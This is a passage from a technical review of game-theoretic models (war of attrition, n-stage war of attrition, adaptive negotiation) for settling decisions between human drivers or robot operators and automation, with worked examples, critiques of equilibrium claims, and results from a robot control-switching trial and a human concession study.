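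If both sides hold the same beliefs, only the symmetric equilibrium remains, which supports Rothfuß's formula as a good approximation when stubbornness is rare. But even a slight difference in beliefs can overturn this result. Myatt shows that as the chance of a stubborn opponent shrinks towards zero, the side that appears weaker almost always gives way immediately, whatever its actual stake. A side appears weaker if it is thought less likely to have a very large stake, because only a side that might have an enormous stake can credibly threaten to wait very long. In a later paper, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (2025), Myatt adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. This would usually favour the driver, since designers can publish how a car scores its options but nobody can do the same for a driver.

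The effect is weaker at realistic levels of stubbornness. Suppose the belief about the driver's stake has a scale of 2.5 instead of 2, and each side has a 1 percent chance of never conceding. The automation then gives way at once only if its stake is below about 1.2, which happens 16 percent of the time. Even if the chance of never conceding were one in a million, the automation would give way at once only 42 percent of the time. Myatt warns that this chance must be very small before exit becomes instant.

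A time limit, such as the one at the junction, can also make the equilibrium unique. Suppose the car tosses a coin if nobody has conceded after eight seconds. In the Rayleigh example, sides with stakes above 3.5 then prefer to wait for the coin, and nobody concedes between 6.5 and 8 seconds. The chance that the contest reaches the deadline rises from 1.8 to 4.7 percent. So a fallback rule changes behaviour before it applies, and a fair one makes deadlock more likely.

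In Gieczewski's model, both sides can see the costs of continuing, but those costs change unpredictably, as they would if traffic kept building up and clearing. Each side concedes once conditions become unfavorable enough to it, which gives a single equilibrium. If conditions change very slowly and the sides are not evenly matched, the side with the larger stake relative to its costs wins immediately. A designer would want this result, but it requires both sides to have information about both stakes, and with that information a driver and a car would have little left to dispute.

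### Exaggeration and stubbornness

The formula only finds the better option if each side acts on its true stake. Suppose designers double the automation's scores, perhaps by accident, so that a stake of 3 counts as 6. The automation would then hold out for 14.7 seconds. A driver with a stake of 4 gives way after 8 seconds, so the car takes the worse option, and by then each side has lost 5.33 points. On the original scale, the automation scores −2.33 by winning, slightly less than the −2.25 it would have scored by acting on its true stake and losing.

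The harm from exaggeration is sometimes harder to see. A side with a stake of 3 that acts as if its stake were 4 wins more often but endures longer contests, and its average payoff falls only from 0.83 to 0.74. The honest concession time is by construction the best one, so exaggerating lowers the payoff, but the loss is so small that a driver who enjoys winning may not notice it.

Over many trips, exaggeration can even benefit the driver. An automation that learns from experience will revise its belief about a driver who keeps holding out. If it raises the scale of that belief from 2 to 3 and keeps using the formula, all its concession times fall by a third, and with a stake of 3 it gives way after 3.5 seconds instead of 5.2. Myatt concludes more generally that players have a reason to invest in seeming to value the prize. Tying the automation's score to something measurable, such as minutes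 of delay, limits exaggeration on its side, but there is no equivalent check on the driver.

A stubborn driver, who never concedes, beats any automation that follows the formula, but the automation can protect itself somewhat by allowing for such drivers. If each side thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is stubborn, the equilibrium concession time drops from 5.2 to 4.7 seconds for a stake of 3, and from 8 to 6.8 seconds for a stake of 4. Any player who will concede does so by about 9.7 seconds, because an opponent still holding out by then is almost certainly stubborn.

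The outcome changes sharply if only one side can be stubborn. Gieczewski notes that in models of this kind, if one side has even a tiny chance of being stubborn and the other is known to have none, the other must surrender immediately. An automated system whose manual promises that it will always give way eventually is in this position, since some drivers never will. By this reasoning, the system should concede at once and the driver leads. To prevent this, designers would have to build a car that sometimes refuses to concede at all, and then decide what it does if the driver also refuses.

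## The n-stage war of attrition: more than two options

With two options, conceding means accepting what the other side wants. At the crossroads there were three options. The driver preferred to go straight on, the automation preferred to turn right, and both ranked the best road, to the left, second. A side that gives up its first choice may move to an option that the other side doesn't want either, so the dispute continues. Each side is therefore unsure which option the other will concede to, as well as when it will concede. If there are four options and the two rankings are unrelated except that the first choices differ, the first concession is to the other side's first choice only one time in three.

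### Offers and stages

*The n-Stage War of Attrition and its Inverse Game* (Rothfuß, Tanaka and colleagues, 2020) extends the war of attrition to more than two options. Each side first offers its favourite option. If the offers differ, either side can offer its next favourite at any time, but neither can withdraw an offer. The contest ends as soon as both have offered the same option. A stage is the period between two successive new offers.

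With $n$ options there can be at most $n-1$ stages, so four options allow at most three. The opening offers cover two options, and a later offer that fails to produce agreement must be one that nobody has made before. That can happen only $n-2$ times, after which the next offer must produce agreement.

In *Mediation*, Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics also forbid players in their bargaining model to withdraw offers. They explain that without this rule, players would briefly offer a compromise to test whether the other was offering it too, then take it back. The rule is less attractive in traffic, where a driver who has offered the left turn may then see a lorry blocking it.

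### When each side concedes

A side's stake in a stage is the difference in value, to that side, between the last option it offered and the next one on its list. A side that values the options at 4, 3, 1 and 0 has successive stakes of 1, 2 and 1. In the model, each of the other side's stakes is a separate draw from the same belief distribution, with density $f$ and cumulative distribution $F$.

Let $T_m$ be the time at which stage $m$ begins, and let $t$ be the time, on the same clock, at which a side will next concede. A side that held out in the previous stage uses

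$$c(t) = c(T_l) + \int_0^{s_l} \frac{x f(x)}{1-F(x)}\,dx$$

where $c$ is the disagreement cost, $l$ is the stage in which the two sides last swapped the roles of holding out and giving way, and $s_l$ is this side's stake in that stage. If they have never swapped, $l$ is 1. A side that gave way uses

$$c(t) = c(T_m) + \int_0^{s_m} \frac{x f(d+x)}{1-F(d+x)}\,dx$$

where $s_m$ is its new stake and $d$ is the sum of its stakes from stage $l$ up to the previous stage. In stage 1, both sides use the first formula, which is then the same as the concession-time formula for two options.

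The shift by $d$ is the belief update. As with two options, the side that gives way learns only that the other side has more at stake. If its own stake was 1, it cuts off the part of its belief about the other's stake below 1 and rescales the rest. The side that held out learns the other's stake exactly, but this doesn't help it because the model assumes that the next stake is independent. That assumption is doubtful, because if scores run from 0 to 10 and a side's first gap is 8, its later gaps can't total more than 2.

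Under the Rayleigh belief of scale 2 from the two-option example, learning that the other side has more at stake makes the losing side hold out longer. At the start, the other side's expected stake was about 2.51. Once that stake is known to be above 1, it exceeds 1 by only 1.75 on average, and the losing side now has to outlast only this excess. Under a belief with many small stakes and a few enormous ones, the losing side would yield sooner.

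### Four options worked through

Rothfuß illustrates the stages with two players and four options. Let the driver be player 1 and the automation player 2:

| Option | Value to driver | Value to automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The driver's list is B, A, C, D, with stakes of 1, 2 and 1. The automation's is C, D, B, A, with stakes of 2, 1 and 1. Rothfuß gives no concession times for this example, but they follow from the earlier Rayleigh belief and the cost $c(t)=t^2/12$. The formulas become $t^2 = T_l^2 + s_l^3$ for the side that held out and $t^2 = T_m^2 + 1.5\,d\,s_m^2 + s_m^3$ for the side that gave way.

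In stage 1, the driver offers B and the automation offers C. The driver will concede after 1.0 second and the automation after 2.83 seconds, so the driver concedes first and adds A to its offers. The automation has not offered A, so there is no agreement.

In stage 2, the driver has a new stake of 2 and has already given up 1. The formula gives $t^2 = 1 + 6 + 8 = 15$, so the driver will hold out until 3.87 seconds. The automation still plans to concede at 2.83 seconds, so it concedes first and adds D, which the driver has not offered either.

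In stage 3, the automation has a stake of 1 and has just given up 2, so $t^2 = 8 + 3 + 1 = 12$ and it will concede at 3.46 seconds. The driver's time is less clear. The printed formula for a side that held out gives $t^2 = 1 + 8 = 9$, or 3.0 seconds. But Rothfuß adds a note that such a side keeps its earlier plan, which was 3.87 seconds. The two readings lead to different agreements:

| Reading | Driver would concede at | First to concede | Agreement | Value to driver and automation | Delay cost to each |
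|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 3.0 s | Driver | C at 3.0 s | 1 and 4 | 0.75 |
| Earlier plan kept | 3.87 s | Automation | B at 3.46 s | 4 and 1 | 1.0 |

The readings agree for a side that has held out since the start. They differ for the driver, who conceded in stage 1 and made the 3.87-second plan with the updated belief. The printed formula returns to the original belief, so the driver becomes quicker to concede just after the automation has conceded, which is odd. Even so, in Rothfuß's strategy the side that held out applies the printed formula, and his diagram of the example also ends with player 1 offering C. The analysis below therefore uses the printed formula, with agreement on C at 3.0 seconds.

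### Treating each stage as the last

Both formulas make the simplifying assumption that each side acts as if the contest will end with the current stage. Rothfuß defends this partly by citing the experiments in which people reason only a step or two ahead, and partly on practical grounds. With full foresight, a side would have to consider every order and timing in which the other might make its offers. Rothfuß reports that this gives no explicit formula and that numerical solutions become almost unmanageable beyond three options. Under the simplifying assumption, calculating each concession time takes one integral, however long the list of options.

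The assumption leaves out what happens if a concession fails. When the driver gives up B for A, the formula counts a loss of 1, as if the driver would get A. But the automation has not accepted A, and the driver ends up with C, a loss of 3. A driver who looked ahead would consider how likely the automation was to accept A, and might wait for it to move first, since its next offer would show what else it would accept.

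Neither A nor D could help in this example. Rothfuß points out that A is worth less to the automation than B, which the driver had already offered. D is worth less to the driver than C. If B and C were the only options, each side's stake would be 3, and under the same belief both would hold out for 5.2 seconds and lose 2.25 points to delay. Adding two options that are bad for both sides shortens the dispute to 3.0 seconds, because the driver now counts a loss of 3 as a loss of 1 followed by a loss of 2.

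Smaller steps make a side yield faster still. A side that moves down its list in three steps of 1 while the other holds out concedes at 1.0, 1.87 and 2.74 seconds. By then it has given up as much as a side that concedes a single step of 3 after 5.2 seconds. A designer who adds intermediate options that the automation scores closely together therefore makes it more compliant, even if nobody would choose them.

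### Does the pair get its best option?

In the example, options B and C each have the highest total value, 5, so agreeing on either is best for the pair before counting delay. A fixed leader, whether the human or the automated system, would have reached that total immediately. The contest also reaches it, but loses 1.5 to delay.

In other cases, the contest settles on a worse option. Suppose the driver values three options at 10, 7 and 0, and the automation values them at 0, 2 and 4. The first option has the highest total, 10. The automation gives way after 2.83 seconds and offers the middle option. The driver concedes at 5.20 seconds, just before the automation would have offered the first option at 5.29. They agree on the middle option, which has a total of 9, and lose 4.5 to delay. The driver's single stake of 3 is larger than either of the automation's stakes of 2, but the automation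 has to give up both before the driver can get the first option.

The crossroads example has a bad outcome for a different reason. If each minute of delay counts as one point, the driver's stakes are 1 and 2, and the automation's are 0.5 and 0.5. The automation offers the left turn at 0.35 seconds and straight on at 0.66 seconds, before the driver is due to offer the left turn at 1.0 seconds. The car goes straight on, which is the slowest road, even though the automation had already offered the left turn, which is the fastest.

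Here the contest does find the option with the best combined score. The delays that the two sides calculate add up to 6 minutes for straight on, 6.5 for left and 8 for right. But these sums count the next street twice, once as the driver sees it and once as the automation's sensors misread it, and making more offers can't correct that error.

### The claim of a unique equilibrium

Rothfuß states that his pair of strategies is a unique perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each side's plan is its best one at every point in the contest, given its belief, and that belief follows from what the other side has done so far. His proof relies on the one-stage assumption, so it shows at most that neither side can do better within the current stage. A side that looked further ahead might still do better.

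Even that more limited claim fails in stage 2 of the example. The automation models the driver's new stake, $x$, as a fresh draw, and a driver with that stake concedes when $t^2 = 1 + 1.5x^2 + x^3$. Under the Rayleigh belief, the driver's rate of conceding at that moment is $t/(6(1+x))$ per second, while the disagreement cost rises by $t/6$ per second. For an automation with a stake of 2, waiting is worthwhile only while $2/(1+x)$ is above 1, which holds until drivers with a stake of 1 concede, at 1.87 seconds. The automation should concede then, rather than at its planned 2.83 seconds. Compared with conceding at the start of the stage, conceding at 1.87 seconds gains it an average of 0.040 points, while the original plan gains it 0.004.

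The belief update also goes wrong after stage 2. The automation gave way with a stake of 2, so it assumes that the driver's stake is above 2, when it is exactly 2. The assumption would be valid if both sides had used the same rule, as they did in stage 1. In stage 2 their rules differed, and any driver with a stake above 1.52 would have outlasted the automation.

One way to repair the model is to let the side that held out also make a new plan. The automation then offers D at 1.87 seconds, and both sides are due to concede at 2.45 seconds. A tie is reasonable because each side would lose 3 by moving from its own first choice to the other's. The published formulas break the tie in the automation's favour, while the note about keeping the earlier plan breaks it in the driver's favour, though neither side has more to lose.

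The uniqueness claim has the same problem it had with two options. Rothfuß infers uniqueness from formulas that give exactly one concession time for each stake, but this doesn't rule out other pairs of rules. The stricter definition of equilibrium doesn't rule them out either, since Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero note that their results for two options extend to perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

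As with two options, a chance that players never concede can remove the extra equilibria. Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, studies several people who each wait for someone else to provide a public good. The players can differ in cost, patience and likely values, but the equilibrium is still essentially unique because each player has some chance of valuing the good at less than it costs, and so never providing it. Rothfuß's model has no players who never concede. Even if it did, Li's result would not establish a unique equilibrium for a list of four roads, because Li's model adds players rather than options.

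### Looking ahead with several options

Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics show that full foresight can be manageable if offers are secret. In their model, two players divide a surplus by choosing from a fixed list of splits. Each tells a mediator which splits it will accept, and the mediator announces a deal once both accept the same one. A better split for one player is worse for the other, so each knows the order in which the other will concede. A driver and an automation choosing among roads lack this information about each other.

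Let $y_k$ be the split a player is about to accept and $y_{k+1}$ the better one it is still demanding. Let $G_k(t)$ be the probability that the other player has accepted $y_k$ by time $t$, and $g_{k+1}(t)$ the rate at which the probability of accepting $y_{k+1}$ is rising. The player concedes when

$$(y_{k+1}-y_k)\,g_{k+1}(t) = z\,(y_k-r)\,\big[G_k(t)-G_{k+1}(t)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the least the player would accept, and $z$ is the rate at which a deal loses value with delay. The left side is the gain from waiting, in case the other player moves to the better split. The right side is the loss from delaying a deal at $y_k$, weighted by the probability that the other player has already secretly accepted it.

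The condition involves only neighbouring options, although the players take all later concessions into account. The later terms cancel because the other player can't see a concession and so can't react to it. Secrecy provides much of what Rothfuß has to assume, though the players' rules still have to be solved for together. A car's computer could in principle collect offers this way, but the driver would have to trust it not to pass their offers to the program holding out against them.

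When offers are visible, a player who concedes accepts less and also reveals weakness. Jarque and colleagues describe a model by Abreu and Gul in which this second effect is so strong that a player who makes any concession must then concede completely. Rothfuß's model leaves this effect out by making each new stake independent of the last.

The two sides may also leave a middle option, such as a third road, unused. *Compromise vs Capitulation in Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ponsati, 1997) analyses a negotiation with two extreme settlements and one compromise. The outcome without any compromise remains an equilibrium when the compromise is available. In other equilibria the two sides sometimes reach the compromise, and some of these equilibria leave both better off on average.

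More compromises are not necessarily better either. Jarque and colleagues calculated equilibria with one, three and seven compromises between the extremes, for players whose minimum demands were uniformly distributed. Total welfare was lowest when players used no compromises, but among the equilibria that used some, it fell as the number of compromises rose. If this carried over to driving, a car would do better to propose one intermediate route than seven. This is a reason to test short lists, but the calculation covers only one symmetric case with secret offers, which is too little to support a design rule.

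### Contests in stages among animals

Biologists study contests that escalate in stages, as when rival stags size each other up, walk side by side, push and finally fight. *Evolutionary Games with Sequential Decisions and Dollar Auctions* (Broom and Rychtář, 2016) models two animals that take turns either to accept a loss to stay in the contest or to give up the resource. If neither gives up before a fixed end, one of them gets the resource at random. Both animals know how much the resource is worth to each of them and how much each loses by staying.

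Working backwards from the end, Broom and Rychtář find that either one animal gives up at once or both stay to the end. An animal that would give up on its fifth turn does better to leave immediately and avoid the losses from the first four. The n-stage contest lasts longer because each side's stakes are private, so neither can work out in advance which will give way.

Contests of intermediate length return when a predator or bad weather might end them early. Suppose the resource is worth 4 to each animal. Staying in the contest takes 1 from each animal on its first move and would take 3 from the first animal on its second. The contest might stop after both have moved once, with a fair draw for the resource. If the chance of this is above one half, the first animal should accept the first loss, then give up if it has to move again. A car approaching a junction could face a similar incentive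 if traffic might close one of the disputed roads and so settle the dispute.

Broom and Rychtář also analyse players who consider only the choice in front of them, which is close to Rothfuß's one-stage assumption. Two players bid in turn for a dollar, each bid is one cent above the last, and the loser also pays. After the first bid of one cent, a player who stays in always adds 2 cents to their own previous bid. If the players remember the whole auction and have unlimited money, there are equilibria in which one of them gives up at once. Without memory, each has a 1 in 50 chance of giving up at every turn, and together they spend an average of 99 cents on the dollar prize.

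Short-sightedness shortened the dispute over the four options because the driver saw the loss from conceding as a series of small steps, and so gave way early. It has the opposite effect in the auction, where bidders keep paying because they see the price of staying in as a series of small payments.

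## Negotiating against a deadline, and a trial with a remotely driven robot

If the driver and the automation are both still holding out when the car reaches the junction, the war of attrition produces no decision. Rothfuß's other equal-authority model, the adaptive negotiation model, avoids this by tying each concession to the deadline. It adapts methods from negotiation theory, which deals mostly with computer programs that bargain with each other. Such programs can agree beforehand on what happens if they fail to reach a deal, but a car and its driver generally can't, so the model has to make sure they reach one.

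### A target that falls as time runs out

The two sides make offers by the same rules as in the n-stage war of attrition, but each now has a target, the lowest value it will currently settle for, which falls as the deadline approaches. When the target reaches the value of the next option on its list, the side offers that option too. The target at time $t$ is

$$v(t) = v_{\max} - (v_{\max} - v_{\min})\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/e}$$

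where $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the values of the side's best and worst options, $T$ is the deadline and $e$ is the concession rate. At $e = 1$ the target falls steadily. At lower rates it stays high and drops late, which is how most people behaved when Rothfuß measured their concessions. For a side that values four options at 7, 5, 3 and 1 and has 12 seconds, the offers come at these times:

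| Concession rate | Offers the option worth 5 | Offers the option worth 3 | Offers the option worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 s | 11.1 s | 12 s |
| 1 | 4 s | 8 s | 12 s |
| 2 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 12 s |

With only two options, this formula has an odd result. The range between best and worst is then the whole stake, so a side concedes exactly at the deadline, however little it has to lose. Rothfuß's main version of the model avoids this by letting the target fall all the way to zero:

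$$v(t) = v_{\max}\left(1 - \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/e}\right)$$

At the junction, the automation scores its preferred road at 10 and the other at 7, while the driver prefers the other road and scores it at 10 and the automation's choice at 4. With eight seconds to decide and a rate of 1 for both, the automation gives way after 2.4 seconds. The driver would have held out for 4.8 seconds, so the car takes the driver's road, which has the higher combined score.

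That result depends on equal concession rates. If the automation conceded at a rate of 0.2, it would hold out for 6.3 seconds, and the driver would concede first despite having twice as much at stake. In the symmetric equilibrium of the war of attrition, a side with a larger stake does best by holding out longer. The negotiation model describes how a side gives way over time, but doesn't show whether giving way at that speed is in the side's interest.

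The second formula is also sensitive to how designers scale the scores. Adding 90 points to the automation's score for each road leaves its stake at 3, but the automation now concedes after a quarter of a second because 97 is close to 100.

### Learning how fast the partner gives way

A side that knew its partner's concession rate could predict how the dispute would end and adjust its own rate. *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* (Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a learning component. The automation starts with a list of rates the partner might have, all equally probable. Each rate implies what the partner should be offering at each moment. When the partner's offer differs from what a rate implies, the automation sets that rate's probability to zero and rescales the others.

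Suppose the partner has the values 7, 5, 3 and 1 from the first example, and the automation considers rates of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2. Under the first formula, the partner would first concede at 9.6, 6.9, 4 and 1.3 seconds, respectively. If the partner has not conceded after five seconds, the automation rules out the two highest rates. Its estimate is then 0.35, the average of the remaining two, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A concession at seven seconds would leave only the rate of 0.5.

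A concession at eight seconds would fit none of the four rates, because the partner's silence would already have ruled out 0.5, and a rate of 0.2 implies a longer wait. Rothfuß suggests giving every rate a little probability again before each update so that the automation can recover from such surprises.

The example assumes that the automation is given the value of each option to the partner. The model can also estimate these values, but one dispute provides very few offers to learn from. A driver who concedes late may have a low concession rate or a large stake, and one concession isn't enough to tell which.

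Once it has an estimate, the automation predicts the outcome for each rate that it could adopt itself. It looks for the rate that maximises

$$V \beta^{t_f}$$

where $V$ is the value of the predicted agreement to the automation, $t_f$ is the time at which the two sides reach it, and $\beta$ is a number up to 1 that designers set lower if they want quicker agreements. Suppose the automation values the same four options in the opposite order, at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and has correctly estimated the partner's rate at 0.5:

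| Automation's rate | Time of agreement | Value to automation | Score if β = 0.9 | Score if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.8 s | 5 | 1.78 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 8.0 s | 3 | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6.9 s | 3 | 1.45 | 0.64 |

At $\beta = 0.9$ the automation should hold out, and at 0.8 it should give way early. The middle rate is the worst choice in both cases, because the automation waits longer than it would at a rate of 2 and gains nothing from the extra wait.

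The automation moves only part of the way towards the best rate if its estimate is uncertain. With a single estimated rate, it moves a fraction $1 - \sigma/r$ of the way, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate and $r$ is the designers' tolerance for risk. With $\sigma = 0.15$, it moves halfway if $r = 0.3$ and doesn't move at all if $r$ is 0.15 or less. Rothfuß advises changing the rate slowly, perhaps only between disputes, because each side's estimate assumes that the other side is not changing.

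### What the guarantee of agreement gives away

Rothfuß proves that two sides will agree before the deadline if both use the version in which the target falls to zero, they never make later offers at the same instant, and at least one side values its worst option above zero. That side's target falls to the value of its worst option before the deadline, and by then it has offered everything on its list, including whatever the other side wants.

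The agreement can still come too late to be useful. With values of 7, 5, 3 and 1 and a rate of 1, the last offer comes 10.3 seconds into the 12 available. At a rate of 0.2 it comes at 11.6 seconds, which leaves 0.4 seconds to carry out the decision. A designer would have to set the deadline some way before the junction.

A human driver might not follow the formula, so a real car has to provide the guarantee on its own. Rothfuß recommends scoring the automation's worst option above zero. This ensures that the automation eventually gives in to any driver willing to wait, and he says it fits current legal requirements.

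Such a driver can exploit the arrangement. By the formula, a driver who scores going straight at 10 and turning left at 9 would concede after 0.8 seconds. The car would then turn left, which is the better choice because the automation has three points at stake and the driver has one. But a driver who knows that the automation gives way after 2.4 seconds can wait and go straight, because this model has no penalty for waiting. In the war of attrition, the same driver would face a growing penalty for disagreement without knowing how long the automation would hold out.

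Learning can make matters worse by letting a stubborn driver win faster on each trip. If the automation predicts that the driver will never concede, every rate leads to the driver's road, and the formula favours the one that gets there soonest. Rothfuß suggests that the automation might instead become equally stubborn, but it can't stay stubborn past the deadline without giving up the guarantee. His study of human concessions suggests that this is a practical concern, since several participants withheld their second offer until the last second.

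| | Adaptive negotiation model | n-stage war of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | The deadline | A disagreement cost that grows with time |
| What determines how long a side holds out | The values of its options and its concession rate | Its stake and its belief about the other side's stakes |
| How it learns about the partner | Estimates the partner's concession rate, mainly for later disputes | Updates its belief after each concession |
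| Agreement by the deadline | Guaranteed if the automation's lowest score is above zero | Not guaranteed |
| What an offer can convey | An option, and extra information such as its importance | An option only |

Rothfuß accordingly recommends the negotiation model for decisions with little time and the war of attrition for those with great uncertainty about the partner.

The choice between the models is less clear-cut than the table suggests. If the cost of disagreement grows without limit near the junction, automation that follows the war-of-attrition model also concedes in time, so a driver who knew this could outwait it in the same way.

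### Two ways to share a remotely driven robot

The first trial of the negotiation model with people concerned whether an operator or the robot's own navigation software should drive a simulated search-and-rescue robot. *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) reports the work, a collaboration between Karlsruhe and the University of Birmingham.

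They started from an existing system called EMICS (expert-guided mixed-initiative control switcher). "Mixed-initiative" means that either side can start a change of control. EMICS compares the robot's motion with the expected motion toward the destination, as computed by a path planner. If the difference is too large, EMICS switches control to the other side, on the assumption that whoever is driving is doing badly. The operator can also switch control at any time, so either side can immediately reverse the other's switch.

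The system works on the assumption that the operator is always willing to take or give up control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, found that this assumption can fail. After an experiment with a physical robot, they named conflict over control as one of two major challenges for such systems. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they had described the switch in control as an "aggressive override" and proposed replacing it with a negotiation interface.

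NEMICS is EMICS with such a negotiation added. A side that wants to change who is driving proposes this on a display, and the two have up to four seconds to agree. The automation gives the current arrangement a score of $1 - g$, where $g$ is the motion error on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives the alternative a fixed score of 0.8. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, it concedes after

$$t = 4\,d^{\,e} \text{ seconds}$$

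(The inequality printed in the thesis is reversed, but the text describes this rule.) Suppose the operator is driving, the error is 0.6 and the concession rate is 1. The automation scores the operator's driving at 0.4 and its own at 0.8, so it requests control and concedes after 1.6 seconds if the operator refuses.

Since $d$ can never exceed 0.8, the automation always concedes before the four seconds are over, so an operator who held out would always win, within 3.2 seconds at a rate of 1. NEMICS used only this basic form of negotiation and did not learn from the operator's behaviour.

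### Collisions during struggles for control

Ten experienced robot operators each drove the robot through the building twice, once with each system, after ten minutes of training. In three of the route's six areas, the operator and the automated system had no reason to fight over control. In one of the others, artificial noise slowed the robot's navigation for 15 seconds, which gave the operator a reason to take over.

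Little there would have triggered a conflict with the automation. Conflicts arose mainly in the remaining two areas, where the operator had to leave the planned path to inspect a victim and three red balls nearby. EMICS classified the detour as bad driving and tried to take control back. The operator's camera also showed some obstacles in these areas that the robot's sensors could not detect.

| Average per operator | EMICS (override) | NEMICS (negotiation) |
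|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 238.4 s | 231.4 s |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Conflicts or negotiations | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 51.7 | 38.8 |

There were 18 collisions with EMICS, 12 of them during conflicts over control, and 8 with NEMICS, only one of them during a negotiation. Outside these disputes, the counts were almost the same, at 6 and 7, so the whole improvement came from the moments when the two sides disagreed. Rothfuß explains that operators fighting for control could not concentrate on obstacles, while the robot made manoeuvres they didn't want.

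Rothfuß reports no significance tests because the group was so small, but his results for individual operators give some idea of how far to trust the averages. Seven operators had fewer collisions with NEMICS, three had the same number and none had more. If the two systems were equally safe, all seven differences would favour the same system only about one time in 64. The time saving is much less certain. Six operators were faster with NEMICS and three were slower, and two of the ten account for most of the net difference. Eight reported a lower workload with NEMICS, but one of the other two reported an increase from 19.1 to 46.7.

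The number of conflicts is not very informative, because a struggle under EMICS and a negotiation under NEMICS are different events. Under NEMICS, operators and automation still disagreed roughly seven times per run, but without seizing control from each other.

Eight of the ten operators found EMICS the more intrusive system. Five found NEMICS more intuitive, and four chose EMICS. One operator pointed out that someone concentrating on the task could miss a negotiation, and suggested a beep to announce it. Another found the display too complex. Several wanted the robot to understand that they were looking for the balls, so that they would not have to keep refusing the same request.

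At least four operators wanted to take control instantly, without negotiating, but expected the robot to ask before it took over. They were in effect asking for human leadership, which the trial did not include. Neither EMICS nor NEMICS was a leader-follower system or used a war of attrition, so the results bear on those models only indirectly. The results are good evidence that letting each side override the other at will is dangerous. A robot that only recommended a change of driver might have prevented the same collisions without any negotiation.

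Better information about the operator may also help. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes another successor to EMICS, HierEMICS, which uses such information when deciding whether to switch control. In tests, HierEMICS had fewer conflicts and collisions than EMICS, and both reductions were statistically significant.

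### Giving way without a deadline

The four-second limit was artificial, since nothing happened to the robot when time ran out. Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann (2022), in *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, argue that such limits would feel unnatural in some tasks. They are developing a hospital robot that walks patients to examination rooms while the patient leans on its arm. The patient may want to cut a corner where the robot would keep to the right of the corridor. The choice between these paths has no natural deadline, and different patients would probably want different artificial ones.

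Their robot instead negotiates one short stretch of movement at a time. It uses the force on its arm to estimate where the patient wants to go, and it keeps to its own path more often when the patient gives way readily. Leadership can therefore shift during a single walk. The rule also rewards stubborn patients, much as the learning component does, though this matters less when the dispute is over which side of a corridor to use. Schneider and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation.

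A newer proposal from Karlsruhe and Aachen also dispenses with the deadline. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, describe a conflict-aware mediator, a program that measures how strongly the human's and the automation's inputs oppose each other and how much they differ in size. It combines these into a conflict index $c$ between 0 and 1, then moves the automation's goal towards the human's:

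$$r_a(k+1) = (1-\lambda_k)\,r_a(k) + \lambda_k\,r_h, \qquad \lambda_k = \eta\, c_k$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_h$ are the automation's and the human's goals, $k$ counts time steps and $\eta$ sets how fast the automation yields. Only the automation's goal moves, so the mediator is closer to gradual human leadership than to a negotiation between equals. Yielding would help if the automation had misjudged where the driver was going, but if the driver was wrong, the automation would move away from a correct goal.

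Varga and colleagues tested the mediator on a simulated point moving in a plane, with the human's and the automation's goals 0.6 units apart. The two inputs kept opposing each other when the automation did not yield. When it did, its goal converged on the human's and the conflict disappeared. This was almost bound to happen, because the simulation told the automation what the human's goal was, and an automated system that steadily yields towards a known goal eventually reaches it. A fairer test of the conflict index would compare it with yielding at a constant rate.

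The printed formula for the index also can't produce the reported result. It passes a sum of nonnegative terms through a logistic function, so the index can't fall below 0.5, but the simulated index falls to zero. With the published settings, an automation following the formula would give up between 1 and 2 percent of the remaining difference every fortieth of a second, even without conflict, and half the difference in under two seconds. Varga and colleagues leave experiments with people and with a physical machine to future work.

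## Fitting the models to people and building an automation from them

An automation that bargains with a driver has to predict when the driver will give way. Both models of equal authority supply a formula for this, but a mathematically sound formula may still describe people badly. *A Study on Human-Machine Cooperation on Decision Level* (Rothfuß, Wörner and colleagues, 2020) therefore recorded when people concede.

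### Conceding to a programmed partner

The researchers had planned to test pairs of people in the same room, but pandemic restrictions in Germany prevented this. Instead, they emailed 27 participants a program that acted as the other side. They excluded three participants who did not try for the highest values and analyzed the remaining 24.

In each decision, participants saw four buttons, each marked with a number of points from 1 to 7. They clicked the option they liked best and could add others later, but could not take any back. The program did the same with its own hidden values. As soon as both had chosen the same option, the participant earned the points marked on it. If that didn't happen within 12 seconds, the participant earned nothing. The main test had 24 of these decisions.

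The program followed the negotiation model, with a target that fell at a constant rate. In one type of decision, the options were worth 7, 5, 3 and 1 to the participant and 1, 3, 5 and 7 to the program. The program added the option worth 3 to the participant after four seconds and the option worth 5 after eight. In some other types, it would offer only one or two options, so participants had to move down their own lists to earn anything.

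Rothfuß and colleagues then fitted both models to each person's concessions. The negotiation model needed one number, the concession rate. For the war of attrition, they assumed a disagreement cost of the form

$$c(t) = \theta_1 t^{\theta_2}$$

and estimated both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For each decision they recorded the largest gap between a predicted and an actual concession time. Over 62 decisions by 16 people, this gap averaged 417 milliseconds for the war of attrition and 420 for the negotiation model. They concluded that both models suit human behaviour, since the errors mostly fell within the three seconds or so that people need to react in driving tasks.

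### How much the close fit proves

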